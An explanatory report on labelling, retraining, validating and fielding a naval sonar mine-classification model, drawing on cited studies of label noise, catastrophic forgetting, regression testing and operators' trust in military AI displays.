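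A security officer then decides who may see the case. Dates and coordinates could reveal where the navy is surveying, but deleting them also removes clues about the seabed. The officer could instead replace the coordinates with a depth and a seabed type. For Maven, the contractor ECS Federal adapted an existing network of virtual enclaves, where a dataset's owners controlled which companies could work on it.

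Finally, a data manager assigns the case to the training or test set and releases it in a numbered version of the dataset. All images of one ledge should go in the same set, because near-copies split between training and validation data inflated validation scores in the Polish sonar experiment.

### Label noise and agreement between experts

Errors and inconsistencies in labels are called label noise. *How Accurate Does It Feel?* (2023) lists several causes, including inattention, ambiguous instructions, ambiguous data and annotators whose understanding of a category changes as they work. When mines are rare, even a low error rate can produce more false mine labels than correct ones. Suppose 1,600 contacts include ten mines, and experts label all ten correctly but mistake 1 percent of the other contacts for mines. The dataset then contains about 26 contacts labeled as mines, of which about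 16 are not mines.

Developers can estimate this noise by giving the same images to several experts. Raw agreement is misleading, because two people who call almost everything harmless will agree most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of agreement and p_e is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose two analysts each call 10 of 100 contacts mine-like, but only five contacts are on both lists. They agree on 90 of the 100 but would be expected to agree on 82 by chance, so kappa is only 0.44.

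Studies outside the military show that agreement between labellers can be low. In *Small Data in Long-Term Environmental Vision* (2026), people used written rules to sort photographs by how much cloud hid the view, yet the median kappa between pairs of labellers was 0.31. Most disagreements were between neighbouring categories, such as "cloudy" and "obscured". The paper recommends making categories only as fine as the measured agreement allows. By that reasoning, a navy whose experts cannot reliably tell two types of mine apart in sonar images should combine them in one class.

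Experts can make the same mistake, so their agreement does not prove that a label is correct. *A Multi-Annotator Study of Segmentation Noise and Uncertainty in Turbid Underwater Images* (2026) compared people's outlines of underwater objects with ground truth. In murky water, annotators were more likely to miss a rock or mark only its bright spots. But their outlines also varied widely in clear images, so better visibility would not have removed all the noise. Using only the best annotator's outline for each object greatly reduced the error, but identifying that annotator requires ground truth.

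A majority vote, the usual way to settle disagreements, discards the minority's view. A soft label keeps that view by recording the share of people who chose each answer. In *Uncovering Anomalous Events for Marine Environmental Monitoring via Visual Anomaly Detection* (2025), 16 people watched underwater video, and half noticed a pipefish's tail in one corner of the picture, which a team of two or three might have missed. The soft label for those frames was 0.5.

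When experts disagree about whether an object is a mine, one dissent may be reason enough to inspect it with a camera. *Terrain characterisation for online adaptability of automated sonar processing* (Guerneve, Loizou and colleagues, 2024) describes mine-hunting software that offers a similar choice. When several passes over the same seabed produce different terrain labels, the operator can have the software keep either the most common label or the one for the most complex terrain. The second option is more cautious because detectors perform worse on complex terrain.

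### Choosing which images to label

Experts cannot label everything a drone records. *Can AI be Easy?* (2026) notes that experts often need hours to label a few cases and make mistakes when they hurry. Active learning reduces the work by picking the examples most worth an expert's time. Developers train a model on a few labelled images and use it to score the unlabelled ones. An expert labels the images with the highest scores, the developers retrain the model, and the cycle repeats until the labelling budget runs out. According to *Distance to Class Prototypes* (2026), active learning methods differ almost entirely in how they calculate the score.

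A simple score measures the classifier's uncertainty, so the expert sees a contact that the classifier rates at 51 percent for "mine" before one it rates at 98 percent. But the most uncertain images are often near-duplicates, such as twenty views of one ledge, so many methods also select for variety.

In *Foundation-Assisted Active Learning for Object Detection Annotation*, Zhang, Zumbrun and colleagues (2026) tested several scores on remote-sensing images, with support from the US Air Force Research Laboratory. Their own method compares the detector's boxes with those from general-purpose image models. It selects images where the boxes match poorly or the detector has low confidence, and then favours objects unlike those already labelled. The table shows mean average precision on a scale from 0 to 100.

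| Labelled images | Random choice | Uncertainty alone | The researchers' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| 50 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 4.7 |
| 100 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 7.2 |
| 300 | 4.0 | 1.3 | 11.3 |

The detector did about as well with 50 chosen images as with 300 random ones. But all these scores are very low, and choosing images may not reduce labelling by the same amount at the level of performance a navy would need. With 50 or more images, choosing by uncertainty alone was worse than choosing at random. Zhang and colleagues argue that a detector with little training places its boxes so erratically that its confidence does not reliably indicate which images are informative.

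*Active-SAOOD* (2026), also on remote-sensing images, reports matching a rival method's performance with one-fifth of the labelling budget. But the two methods used different kinds of label, so the result depends on the price the researchers assumed for each.

Selecting images by uncertainty score will miss a mine that the classifier labels as a rock with high confidence. As with an adversarial search, the error rate on images selected by active learning does not estimate the error rate in the field.

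### Finding the misses that nobody reports

Users see false alarms but rarely see misses. Suppose a survey area contains 50 mines. The classifier marks 40 of them, along with 60 harmless objects, and rejects 10,000 other contacts, including the remaining ten mines. The crew checks the 100 marked contacts and reports 60 errors, all false alarms. Developers then retrain the model on these reports. On the same survey, the new version marks only 20 harmless objects, so reported errors fall by two thirds, but it finds only 32 mines, so misses rise from 10 to 18.

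The same bias is likely in other targeting software. At the Ivy Sting briefing, Welch said soldiers could quickly reject false targets because they were "not searching everywhere". Searching less speeds up their work, but it also gives them little chance to notice a target the software has missed.

A random audit can correct the bias. The crew draws contacts at random from those the classifier rejected, and a diver or camera identifies each one. If none of 300 contacts is a mine, the crew can use the rule of three to conclude with 95 percent confidence that mines make up less than about 1 percent of all the rejected contacts.

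That 1 percent is a share of the rejected contacts, not of the mines. One percent of 10,000 rejected contacts is 100, so a classifier that found 40 mines could still have missed about 70 percent of the mines in the survey. In the example, where ten mines remain, an audit of 300 rejected contacts would miss all of them about 74 percent of the time. To show that the classifier had missed no more than a tenth of the mines, the crew would have to inspect about 4,500 rejected contacts and find no mines.

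The crew can inspect more contacts where it expects more misses, as long as it knows each contact's chance of selection. Suppose 1,000 of the rejected contacts lie on rock and 9,000 on sand, and the crew inspects 200 on rock and 100 on sand. Each contact inspected on rock represents five, so finding two mines there would suggest about ten among the 1,000. If the crew found none on sand, there could still be about 270 among the 9,000.

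The limit also depends on how reliably the inspection detects mines. If an analyst only rechecks the sonar images and recognises 80 percent of mines, finding none in 300 contacts supports an upper limit of about 1.25 percent on the share that are mines, instead of 1 percent. The crew should also inspect random patches of seabed where the software found no contact, because it may have failed to flag a partly buried mine.

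Simulation is an easier way to check recognition software. Guerneve and colleagues insert simulated objects into real sonar images and run the software on the result. Because they know where they put each object, they can count the misses. Repeating this at many positions produces a map of the detection rate, and the drone can return to areas where the rate is low. The process takes between half a second and a minute per image, fast enough to run on board. It can only test for objects that engineers know how to model, and a simulated echo may be easier or harder to detect than a real one.

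### Fatigue, rank, blame and deception

Users also fail to report errors they have noticed. Army Times' *Early drops of new Army command software delight artillerists in drill* (2025) reports that crews using the Army's old artillery software had got used to working around its problems. Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in US military accidents, found the same habit among users of the navigation system on the destroyer USS John S. McCain, which collided with a tanker in 2017. Operators told Navy investigators that they regularly disabled the touch screen to avoid accidental rudder changes and ignored fault notifications they found hard to interpret. When the Navy surveyed ships' crews after the collision, their main comment was that they preferred mechanical controls. A navy that regularly asks every crew about its classifier may learn of problems that crews would not report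 unprompted.

Tired users notice less, and federal investigators found that the McCain's bridge crew was acutely fatigued at the time of the collision. If each record includes the time and the length of the watch, analysts can check whether sailors reject alarms faster towards the end of a watch.

Rank can distort labels, because a junior analyst may hesitate to disagree with an officer who has already called a contact a mine. Labellers should therefore record their answers before discussing them. Companies also don't always act on advice from people with operational experience. Ding describes Matt Jaffe, an engineer on the Navy's Aegis combat system who had used its forerunners in the Vietnam War. He urged his employer to display how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing, but the company did not do so. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, which used Aegis, shot down an Iranian airliner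 after reporting that it was descending when it was climbing.

Fear of blame also discourages reporting. The 153-page official report on the Vincennes mentions the captain more than 70 times but never the company that developed Aegis. After the McCain collision, the Navy dismissed the ship's top officers but did not hold the system's developers accountable. A sailor who expects a similar inquiry has little reason to admit accepting a wrong output.

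To encourage candid reporting in civil aviation, NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System for the US aviation regulator since 1976. Pilots and air traffic controllers send their reports to NASA, which removes their names and has no power to punish them. The regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if the pilot filed a report within ten days. A navy could similarly send reports about its sonar classifier to an office outside the chain of command. Anonymity would be harder to protect, because developers need the sonar image, and anyone with the mission log could use the image to identify the ship.

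Enemies may also try to corrupt the data. *A New Vision of Collaborative Active Learning* (2015) allows for experts who make mistakes but assumes that none are malicious. An enemy without access to the labelling system could still scatter harmless objects of a distinctive shape, wait for crews to report them as false alarms and for developers to retrain the model, and then lay mines of the same shape. Developers could guard against this by investigating any sudden run of similar reports before using them for training.

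### Feedback in US exercises

The Pentagon has tried to speed up feedback by seating software engineers next to staff from military headquarters during its Global Information Dominance Experiments, which take place every 90 days. Colonel Matthew Strohmeyer, who ran the series, told CSIS that users tell the engineers directly what works, and the engineers see how their code affects the work.

Probasco saw a similar arrangement at Scarlet Dragon, the exercises in which the 18th Airborne Corps developed the Maven Smart System. Engineers taught soldiers to use the software and noted which features frustrated them. When soldiers noticed that changing weather had made an algorithm less accurate, they worked with the developers to improve it across different weather conditions. Their report of an edge case led to a better algorithm, although Probasco gives no accuracy figures from before and after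 the change. Operators also switched off algorithms when they noticed a loss of accuracy. Switching an algorithm off may be sensible during a mission, but it stops the supply of corrections unless the software keeps running in the background. According to the Department of War (formerly the Defense Department), Scarlet Dragon now takes place three times a year.

The Army uses the same approach in NGC2. Welch said at Ivy Sting 2 that developers could work on soldiers' feedback overnight. He also described plans for a pipeline through which industry would quickly address gaps that the Army reports in models (Heininger, 2025, *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control*). After a larger exercise in May 2026, Major Emerson Davis said that working directly with industry teams had made fixes faster (Bailey and Walker, 2026, *Ivy Mass exercises NGC2 at division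 scale*). These accounts come from the Army's own publications and mostly concern speed.

Ding's cases show how differently organisations can respond to a known problem. During the evacuation of Kabul in 2021, the Air Force's Kessel Run software unit used feedback from users to fix an overloaded flight-planning tool within 12 hours. Training exercises had already shown that the Patriot air defence system had difficulty telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones when US Patriot units shot down a British and an American aircraft during the Iraq War in 2003. A Pentagon advisory panel later wrote that it "remains puzzled" that nobody had properly fixed the fault. Both cases involved conventional software, in which engineers can often correct a fault without changing everything else, whereas retraining a model is less predictable.

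None of these accounts gives the share of reports that led to a changed model. To calculate it, a programme would have to count the reports it received, those it kept after triage, and those that led to a new version that passed a test on the reported case. Exercises would be a good start, because the organisers know where the targets are and can also count the ones the software missed. At Ivy Sting 2, however, Major General Patrick Ellis said that the recognition software was working mainly against one target, whose location his staff roughly knew. An exercise with many targets in places unknown to the crews would show how many the software missed and how many of those misses the crews reported.

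## Retraining a model and validating the new version

In the rocky strait, version 14 of the classifier marked 12 of 100 harmless contacts as mines, compared with 1 percent on sand. If analysts label the rock images and developers train version 15 on them, it will probably raise fewer false alarms on rock. But it may also miss mines on sand that version 14 would have found. The navy needs evidence on both points before crews use version 15.

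### From trigger to release

Retraining is a loop of eight steps. Each step ends in a release gate, where the team continues only if it has the evidence it agreed to require.

| Step | What the team does | Evidence needed to go on | Without that evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Trigger | Checks whether the fielded version makes too many errors | An error rate above an agreed limit, from a random sample with ground truth | Keep the version and continue monitoring |
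| 2. Data selection | Divides confirmed cases between training and testing | A recorded source and label for each case, and no object or site in both sets | Collect or relabel cases |
| 3. Training | Trains a candidate on old and new examples | Better validation results on the reported fault | Change the data or settings |
| 4. Regression tests | Runs both versions on cases the old one handled | Few lost cases, and an explanation for every lost mine | Return to step 2 or 3 |
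| 5. Independent test | Has outsiders test the candidate on withheld cases | Required detection and false-alarm rates on each seabed, with confidence limits | Return to step 2 |
| 6. Trial beside the old version | Runs the candidate on live data without showing crews its output | Checked disagreements that favour the candidate, and acceptable speed on the drone's computer | Return to step 3 |
| 7. Limited release | Gives the candidate to one unit | Error rates and workload within limits | Roll back to the old version |
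| 8. Full release | Gives the candidate to every unit | Monitoring results that match the trial | Roll back to the old version |

The team should set the limits before it sees the results, regardless of who has the authority to approve a release. If the navy's limit for false alarms were 5 percent, the result in the strait would justify retraining, because even the lower end of its confidence interval is about 6 percent. A shift alarm alone would not justify retraining, because accuracy may not have changed. Department of Defense guidance lists retraining as one response to drift, along with collecting more data and generating new synthetic data. Under the same guidance, programmes should also develop metrics for deciding when to retrain.

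### Catastrophic forgetting

If all the new training examples show rock, the network's errors on sand don't affect how its parameters are adjusted, and the adjustments can overwrite what it had learned about sand. Engineers call this catastrophic forgetting.

The simplest remedy is replay, in which developers mix old examples into the new training data. *Learning on the Fly* (2026), a paper on object detection by indoor drones, describes a variant that favours the old images on which recall has dropped most.

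Developers who cannot keep old data can instead limit changes to the parameters. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) minimises

loss = error on new examples + λ × Σ Iᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

where θᵢ is the new value of a parameter, θᵢ* is its old value, Iᵢ estimates how much the old tasks depend on it, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A related method, distillation, penalises changes in the model's outputs instead of its parameters. A third approach freezes most of the old network and trains a small adapter, a set of additional parameters, for each update.

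De Bodinat and colleagues tested replay in simulated sonar missions, retraining a detector after every ten images. In missions that crossed several kinds of seabed, training only on the latest images lowered mean average precision by 4.0 points from 80.5. Adding random images from the original training set produced a gain of 3.6 points instead. The gain rose to 5.3 points when the team chose both old and mission images for their similarity to the current seabed. On missions over a single kind of seabed, training on the latest images alone gained 2.2 points. The team scored the detector on the current mission and did not measure how well it still worked on the original seabeds.

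*Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting* (Rabie, Panagamuwa and Kyriakopoulos, 2026), a British study funded by the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, gives a broader comparison of 18 methods for preserving what a network has learned. The network learned 54 radar waveforms in ten successive groups. In one setting, the network was given each test signal's group, so it chose among only five or six waveforms. In the other, it chose among all 54. The table shows F1 scores (from 0 to 100) after the last group, with five passes through each group's data.

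| Training method | Group known | Group unknown |
|---|---|---|
| New data only | 25.3 | 0.9 |
| Penalty on parameter changes (EWC) | 59.3 | 0.9 |
| Separate parameters for each group (PackNet) | 58.9 | – |
| Distillation without old data | 67.0 | 8.3 |
| Replay | 67.3 | 40.5 |
| Best combination of methods | 74.2 | 48.2 |
| All data together | 73.0 | 72.5 |

When the group was unknown, EWC did no better than training on new data alone. Its penalty protected the parameters important for classifying the old waveforms, but it could not stop the new waveforms from displacing the old ones in the shared final layer. Replay worked much better, although it stored only 5,120 examples, about 1 percent of the training data. A classifier that has to learn a new mine type faces the harder setting, where the group is unknown, because the crew may know the sea area but does not know which type of mine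 is there.

The experiment was easier than field use in some ways. The signals were synthetic, although some had been transmitted and received on real hardware. Every label was correct, and the researchers told the software when a new group began.

Freezing the main network does not prevent forgetting either. *Optical-Guided Neural Collapse for SAR Few-Shot Class Incremental Learning* (2026) describes a radar classifier that started with 17 types of target and learned seven types of aircraft one at a time, from few examples. The developers updated only small adapters and the layers just before the output. Accuracy still fell from 99.7 to 76.5 percent, and four rival methods ended between 71.6 and 75.5 percent. Part of the fall reflects the difficulty of the new aircraft and the larger number of possible answers. In *P-SER*, Wang, Zhao and Wang (2026) trained a network to recognise ships from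 radar profiles. They also added an adapter at each update, and they kept no old examples. To help the network retain old classes, they tied its features to physical properties such as a ship's extent. Its average accuracy on two datasets was 2.14 and 1.61 percent above that of the next-best methods, with at most about a third of the parameters.

Developers who still have the old data should usually retrain on all of it. In the harder radar setting, this scored 24 points higher than the best alternative. Mine-hunting datasets are also small, so saving computation is a poor reason to leave any data out. The other methods are useful when secrecy or limited storage prevents the people retraining the model from using old images, for instance aboard a ship.

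### New errors behind a better average

Even an update that improves accuracy can damage cases that the old version handled. Researchers call a case that goes from right to wrong a negative flip, and one that goes from wrong to right a positive flip. The change in accuracy is the difference between their rates:

change in accuracy = positive flip rate − negative flip rate

Out of ten cases, an update that fixes one and breaks another gives the model the same accuracy as an update that fixes three and breaks three, but the second update is more likely to surprise users.

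*Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (Ricci, Biondi and colleagues, 2025) measured the errors introduced by updating a model to add new classes, using ImageNet photographs. In one comparison, the error rate on the old classes fell from 25.55 to 22.32 percent, but 6.14 percent of the test images from those classes went from right to wrong. About 9.4 percent must therefore have gone from wrong to right, so the update introduced roughly two errors for every three it corrected.

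Malware detection is a closer parallel to mine hunting, because an adversary can reuse an old threat. In *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection*, Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues (2025) found that updates caused detectors to miss up to 3 to 6 percent of the malware they had previously caught, even with methods designed to prevent forgetting. An enemy may likewise lay an old type of mine, so lost detections still matter even when the new version handles recent types better.

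Developers can reduce negative flips during training. Ghiani and colleagues penalised the new model for departing from the old model's outputs, especially on examples the old model had classified correctly, and cut negative flips by up to half. Ricci and colleagues favoured the old classes in training and used both the old model and an independently trained new one as guides. In another ImageNet comparison, their method reduced negative flips from 9.15 to 6.09 percent and barely changed the overall error rate.

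*Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes another approach, which combines the old model's predictions with the new model's. A navy could run both versions and raise an alarm if either detects a mine. This would preserve every detection by version 14 on the same image, but also all its false alarms on rock. The approach is therefore better suited to an update meant to find a new type of mine than to one meant to reduce false alarms.

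In a regression test, the team checks for negative flips by running both versions on stored cases that the old one classified correctly and examining every case the new one gets wrong. It should count mines separately from harmless objects, because classifying a hundred more rocks correctly does not make up for missing a mine. If version 15 finds all of 60 independent mines that version 14 found, then by the rule of three the negative flip rate on such mines is below about 5 percent with 95 percent confidence. A set containing only famous past failures would not support that figure, because it would not be a random sample of the old version's successes.

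### Comparing two versions on the same cases

Running both versions on the same cases also makes it easier to tell which is better. Cases that both get right, or both get wrong, do not favour either version. If the versions are equally good, each has a 50% chance of being the correct one in a case that only one gets right.

Suppose they disagree on ten independent cases, and version 15 is right on nine of them. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 9 to 1, in either direction, is

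p = 2 × (1 + 10) / 2¹⁰ ≈ 0.02

The 1 is the number of ways version 15 could win all ten disagreements, and the 10 is the number of ways it could lose exactly one. Doubling the sum includes the corresponding results in favour of version 14. A 9 to 1 split is fairly strong evidence that version 15 is better on cases like these. An 8 to 2 split adds 45 ways to the sum and gives a p of about 0.11, which is weak evidence. With only five disagreements, even a 5 to 0 split gives a p of about 0.06.

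Testing both versions on the same cases makes better use of scarce data. If the ten disagreements came from 100 shared cases, version 14 might have got 85 right and version 15 might have got 93. If the team had instead tested each version on a different set of 100 cases and got the same totals, a standard test would have given a p-value of about 0.07.

The result does not measure how much the improvement matters. A 9 to 1 split among 10,000 contacts is a gain of less than a tenth of a percentage point, and the one new error may be on a mine while the nine corrected errors are on rocks. An 8 to 2 split does not show that the versions are equally good, either. The test also assumes that cases are independent, so ten images of the same ledge should count as one.

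### How a test set wears out

Each time developers use the same test cases to choose between candidates, they fit the choice slightly to those cases. Suppose they train 20 candidates that each find 90 percent of mines and make independent errors. On a test with 50 mines, the highest-scoring candidate will find 48 or 49 on average, or about 97 percent, although it is no better than the others. This overestimate is smaller for real candidates, because they share much of their training data and make many of the same errors. It grows with the number of candidates and is largest in small test sets.

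Detailed feedback makes the problem worse. If testers tell developers that version 15 missed a tilted cylinder beside a ledge, the developers will reasonably add images of tilted cylinders. The next version may then pass that case without being any better at handling unexpected cases.

An outside test team can keep a test set useful for longer by reporting only whether a candidate passed, limiting the number of attempts, recording every use of the data, and replacing some cases after each release. The Department of Defense allows for several independent test sets in addition to the developers' own, so a team could reserve one for major releases. But the team should disclose the details of a dangerous failure if developers need them to correct it. It can then move that case to the regression set, which developers may use as often as they like because it is meant to catch known faults, not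 to estimate reliability.

### Dividing rare field cases

Experiments with the MSTAR radar collection give another reason to divide field cases by object and site rather than by image. According to *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (2026), accuracy on the standard MSTAR test has been close to 99 percent for several years. Heiligers and Huizing found that a network with 97.6 percent accuracy relied on the background for six of the ten vehicle types. Zhou and colleagues found that accuracy fell to between 50 and 60 percent when they swapped the backgrounds in the test images.

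When there are very few objects, no split between training and testing is satisfactory. Suppose crews have confirmed 12 mines of a new type. If developers train on eight and test on four, a perfect score shows, with 95 percent confidence, only that the detection rate is at least 47 percent. A perfect score on all 12 would raise that minimum to 78 percent, but no mines would be left for training.

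The same case can serve first as a test and later as training data, but not the reverse. The team can run version 14 on all 12 mines to measure the fault. Developers can then train three trial models, each on eight mines, and test each on the other four, so that every mine serves as a test once. If the results are good, they can train version 15 on all 12. The trial results show how well the training method works, but developers still need to test version 15 itself on other examples, such as replicas or the next mines that crews find. Developers should assign mines to the groups at random, since they might otherwise put the clearest images in the test.

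### Trial releases and rollback

In a shadow trial, the old and new versions process the same images, but the crew sees only the old version's results. A drone with a small computer can store its images so the team can run the new version after recovering the drone. If the versions disagree on 40 of 10,000 contacts, the team can compare the versions by identifying only those 40. This takes much less work than identifying every contact, but it leaves out mines that both versions missed. To estimate the total number of misses, the team still needs a random audit or replica mines.

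A shadow trial does not show how crews respond to the new version. If the new version marks more objects, crews may check each one less carefully. Releasing it to one unit can reveal this while the other units keep the old version. False alarms appear within days, but confirmed misses may take weeks, so a first week without confirmed misses is little evidence that the new version finds mines. Laying replica mines in the unit's area would shorten the wait.

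Rollback means returning to the previous version. The team must keep the old model's parameters, its alarm threshold and the software that prepares its images, because an old model may behave differently with new software. The team should practise the rollback before releasing a new version. Restoring version 14 brings back its false alarms on rock and does not correct decisions that crews made using version 15. If version 15 was missing mines, the navy must run version 14 on the stored images and re-examine any route it declared clear while using version 15.

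### The dispute over speed

Supporters of fast updates point out that a fielded model will meet conditions missing from its training data. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a chapter of their study for the US Air Force, concludes that deploying AI safely and effectively requires repeated monitoring and retraining. The Department of Defense's *Software Developmental Test and Evaluation in DevSecOps Guidebook* (2025) also favours frequent small releases, supported by automated testing and the reuse of earlier test results. It places regression tests at several stages before deployment.

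Retraining calls for caution because the old test results came from a different model. The Department of Defense acknowledges in its AI guidance that continuous retraining makes fixed test configurations "a thing of the past". It warns that a changed model and its data may need to be validated again, and expects the extra testing to increase costs and affect schedules. Test teams that would normally shrink after fielding have to stay in place. At the time of the National Academies study, the Air Force was not prepared for continuous deployment. The study called for testing each retrained model under both old and newly observed conditions. According to the study, units with poor communications might also have to retrain models themselves. Several units could then have different versions, each needing its own validation evidence.

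An update that helps a model detect a new type of mine can still lower its overall detection rate. Suppose the new type makes up a tenth of all mines, and the update raises detection of that type from 40 to 80 percent. That adds four percentage points to the overall rate. If the same update lowers detection of the other types from 95 to 90 percent, it subtracts 4.5 points, for a net drop of half a point. The improvement is easy to see because developers were looking for it, but a regression test on 20 randomly chosen mines of the other types could show no loss 36 percent of the time.

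Delaying an update also carries a risk, which testers seldom measure. If the update had no such side effect, every month of further testing would leave crews with a classifier that misses 60 percent of the new mines. Whether delay or early release is riskier depends on how quickly the enemy and the seabed change, and on how reliably the regression tests catch losses in performance. Faster updates, such as those reported for the Navy's mine-hunting models, reduce only the risk from delay.

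### Matching the tests to the change

A compromise is to test a small change less than a large one. The difficulty is deciding what counts as small.

| Change | Old evidence that still applies | Main new tests |
|---|---|---|
| New alarm threshold | Stored scores, from which the team can recalculate every past result | Fresh cases that played no part in choosing the threshold |
| Adapter used only in one sea area | Results elsewhere, if the software switches the adapter off completely | Full tests in that area, and tests of the switch |
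| Retraining of the whole network | Test cases, and old results as a basis for comparison | Regression, independent and shadow tests |
| New sonar or network design | Some test cases, if they suit the new system | Nearly the full original programme |

The case for a smaller test is strongest when crews can switch an adapter off, because doing so restores the original network. Crews don't have this fallback if the adapter is always on. The number of changed parameters doesn't reliably indicate how much the model's behaviour has changed. The radar classifier, for example, lost accuracy even though most of its network was frozen. Testers should therefore measure how often the two versions disagree on a broad set of unlabelled images as well. If the versions disagree much more often than expected, the team can require the larger test.

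Teams can also reuse evidence from the old version if the new tests show the two versions are similar. The Acquisition Innovation Research Center's *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation* (2023), written for the Pentagon's operational test office, describes work on combining results from contractors, simulations and successive test phases to speed up fielding.

Small tests can also let losses accumulate. If the test allows each weekly update to be one percentage point worse than the last, performance could fall by ten points over ten updates even if each one passes. The team can guard against this by comparing each candidate with a fixed reference version as well as the previous version, and by repeating the full independent test at set intervals. Neither the small tests nor the full one will detect worse performance on a type of mine that the navy has never seen.

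## Experiments on how displays affect operators' trust

If version 15 passes all its tests and reaches the fleet, its value will depend on how crews use its output. Sailors who ignore its alarms get no benefit from the classifier, but if they accept every alarm, they can't correct its mistakes. Developers try to prevent both problems with a trust interface, the part of a display that shows users how far to rely on an output. Most experiments on such displays have used students or members of the public, but a few recent ones involved soldiers, officers and cadets.

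### Appropriate reliance

Reliance is appropriate when a user accepts the model's correct outputs and rejects its wrong ones.

| | Model is right | Model is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| User accepts | Appropriate acceptance | Over-reliance |
| User rejects | Unwarranted rejection | Appropriate rejection |

Automation bias is a tendency to rely on software more than its accuracy warrants. It can lead a sailor to confirm a false alarm (an error of commission) or to overlook a mine because the software marked nothing (an error of omission). Other users reject correct outputs. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion when the cause is distrust of the machine.

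A user can trust a model to the right degree on average and still rely on it badly. Suppose a classifier labels each of 100 contacts as a mine or harmless and gets 80 right, and a sailor accepts 80 of its answers at random. On average, the sailor accepts 64 correct answers and rejects 4 wrong ones, and so judges 68 contacts correctly. Accepting every answer would have given 80. To do better than the classifier, the sailor has to recognise which answers are wrong.

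A trust questionnaire measures an attitude, so it cannot show how someone relies on a system. Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that people may rely on a system they distrust because they have to. Agreement with the model is also weak evidence of reliance, since the user might have reached the same answer alone. Of the 22 studies they reviewed, 20 used a step-by-step procedure in which participants typically answer, see the advice and then answer again. A mine-hunting display normally shows the software's mark first, so the sailor may never form an independent opinion.

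### From a monitoring signal to an action

Suppose the classifier's raw scores give 94 percent confidence that an object in the rocky strait is a mine. Developers and crews still have to turn that number into a decision, and they can make mistakes at each step.

| Step | Example | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Score | The classifier gives "mine" 94 percent | It gives a new type of mine a confident "rock" |
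| Calibration | Developers correct for overconfidence, which lowers the figure to 74 percent | They worked out the correction on sand |
| Display | The sailor sees a percentage, a warning, similar past contacts or "no answer" | The sailor misreads the display or stops noticing it |
| Action | A rule requires a second sonar pass below 80 percent | The crew has no time for the pass |

Calibration can also fail because mines are rarer at sea than in the calibration data. If half of the contacts in those data were mines, a probability of 74 percent that was correct for those data would correspond to only about 2 percent in a strait with one mine for every 159 other contacts, assuming that each kind of object looks the same in both places. A sailor who took the displayed 74 percent literally would expect far too many mines.

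The other displays also have weaknesses. Sailors may stop responding to warnings of an unfamiliar seabed if most turn out to be harmless. Software that shows similar past contacts can draw only on its records, so for a new mine disguised as a rock, it might show three confirmed rocks and make the wrong answer look well supported.

When a model declines to answer, a person must decide but may still be influenced by the model. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which a model had low confidence, of which it got 46 right and 76 wrong. Showing people the model's two most likely answers made them more accurate when the model was right but gave no meaningful gain when it was wrong. In those cases, they adopted wrong answers more often than not. The researchers did not see this pattern when people answered smaller parts of each question without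 seeing the model's answers. When a sonar classifier declines to classify a contact, the display should therefore probably hide its best guess until the sailor has answered.

The second look has to provide new evidence, such as a sonar pass from another angle. A second AI model may be a poor check, because two sonar classifiers trained on the same surveys could easily agree on the same mistake. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) reports a question-answering experiment in which people with a correct answer switched to a wrong AI answer 1.7 percent of the time, but more than 10 percent of the time when several AIs agreed on it. People missed 3.9 percent of their opportunities to benefit from correct AI advice, but 64.5 percent when one AI had confirmed their own wrong answer.

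### Military personnel and senior officers

The legal scholar Yahli Shereshevsky and two colleagues built a replica of a real AI targeting display for *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*. They tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. More detailed information eliminated the difference, Shereshevsky reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026).

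The researchers found no evidence of automation bias, but Shereshevsky cautions that this is one study with clear limitations. Their comparison shows which source participants preferred, but not whether they approved the right strikes. Eliminating the difference could mean that participants became better at judging the software's advice, or only that they accepted more of it.

Military medical researchers have tested whether people trust an AI more if it shares their priorities. Slides from MHSRS, a US military health research symposium, report that this similarity predicted trust among 64 medical personnel. British military medics took part in related trials in October 2025, according to the UK government. They learned only afterwards that they had been dealing with an AI, and analysis of the results was still under way when UK Defence Journal's *AI tested to support battlefield medical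 decisions* appeared. Even if shared priorities increase trust, they do not make the AI more accurate, and a medic and an AI with the same priorities could both overlook the same casualty.

Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. Each officer read nine descriptions of an imaginary military AI system, with nine features varied at random, and rated how much they would trust it. Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. Average stated trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. It was 0.68 when humans shared control and 0.59 when the system was fully autonomous.

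A system's consequences affected officers' trust more than its precision did. Trust was 0.31 lower for systems that caused the most civilian deaths than for those that caused the fewest. International regulation raised trust by about 0.09 compared with no regulation. Designers can learn from these results what officers want to know before they adopt a system, but not whether the same officers would notice a wrong output.

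### Cadets and the public

The American political scientists Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn ran the best-known experiment on automation bias in military decisions. In 2022 they asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail. After most first answers, participants received a recommendation from an adviser and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still being tested. The advice was as likely to be wrong as right, whatever the description.

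People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice, while those with moderate experience were the most prone to automation bias. People with more experience relied on AI in a more balanced way, according to *Automation bias rates in military AI decision-making scenarios* (2026), a summary of the study. However, only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered the two factual questions about AI correctly.

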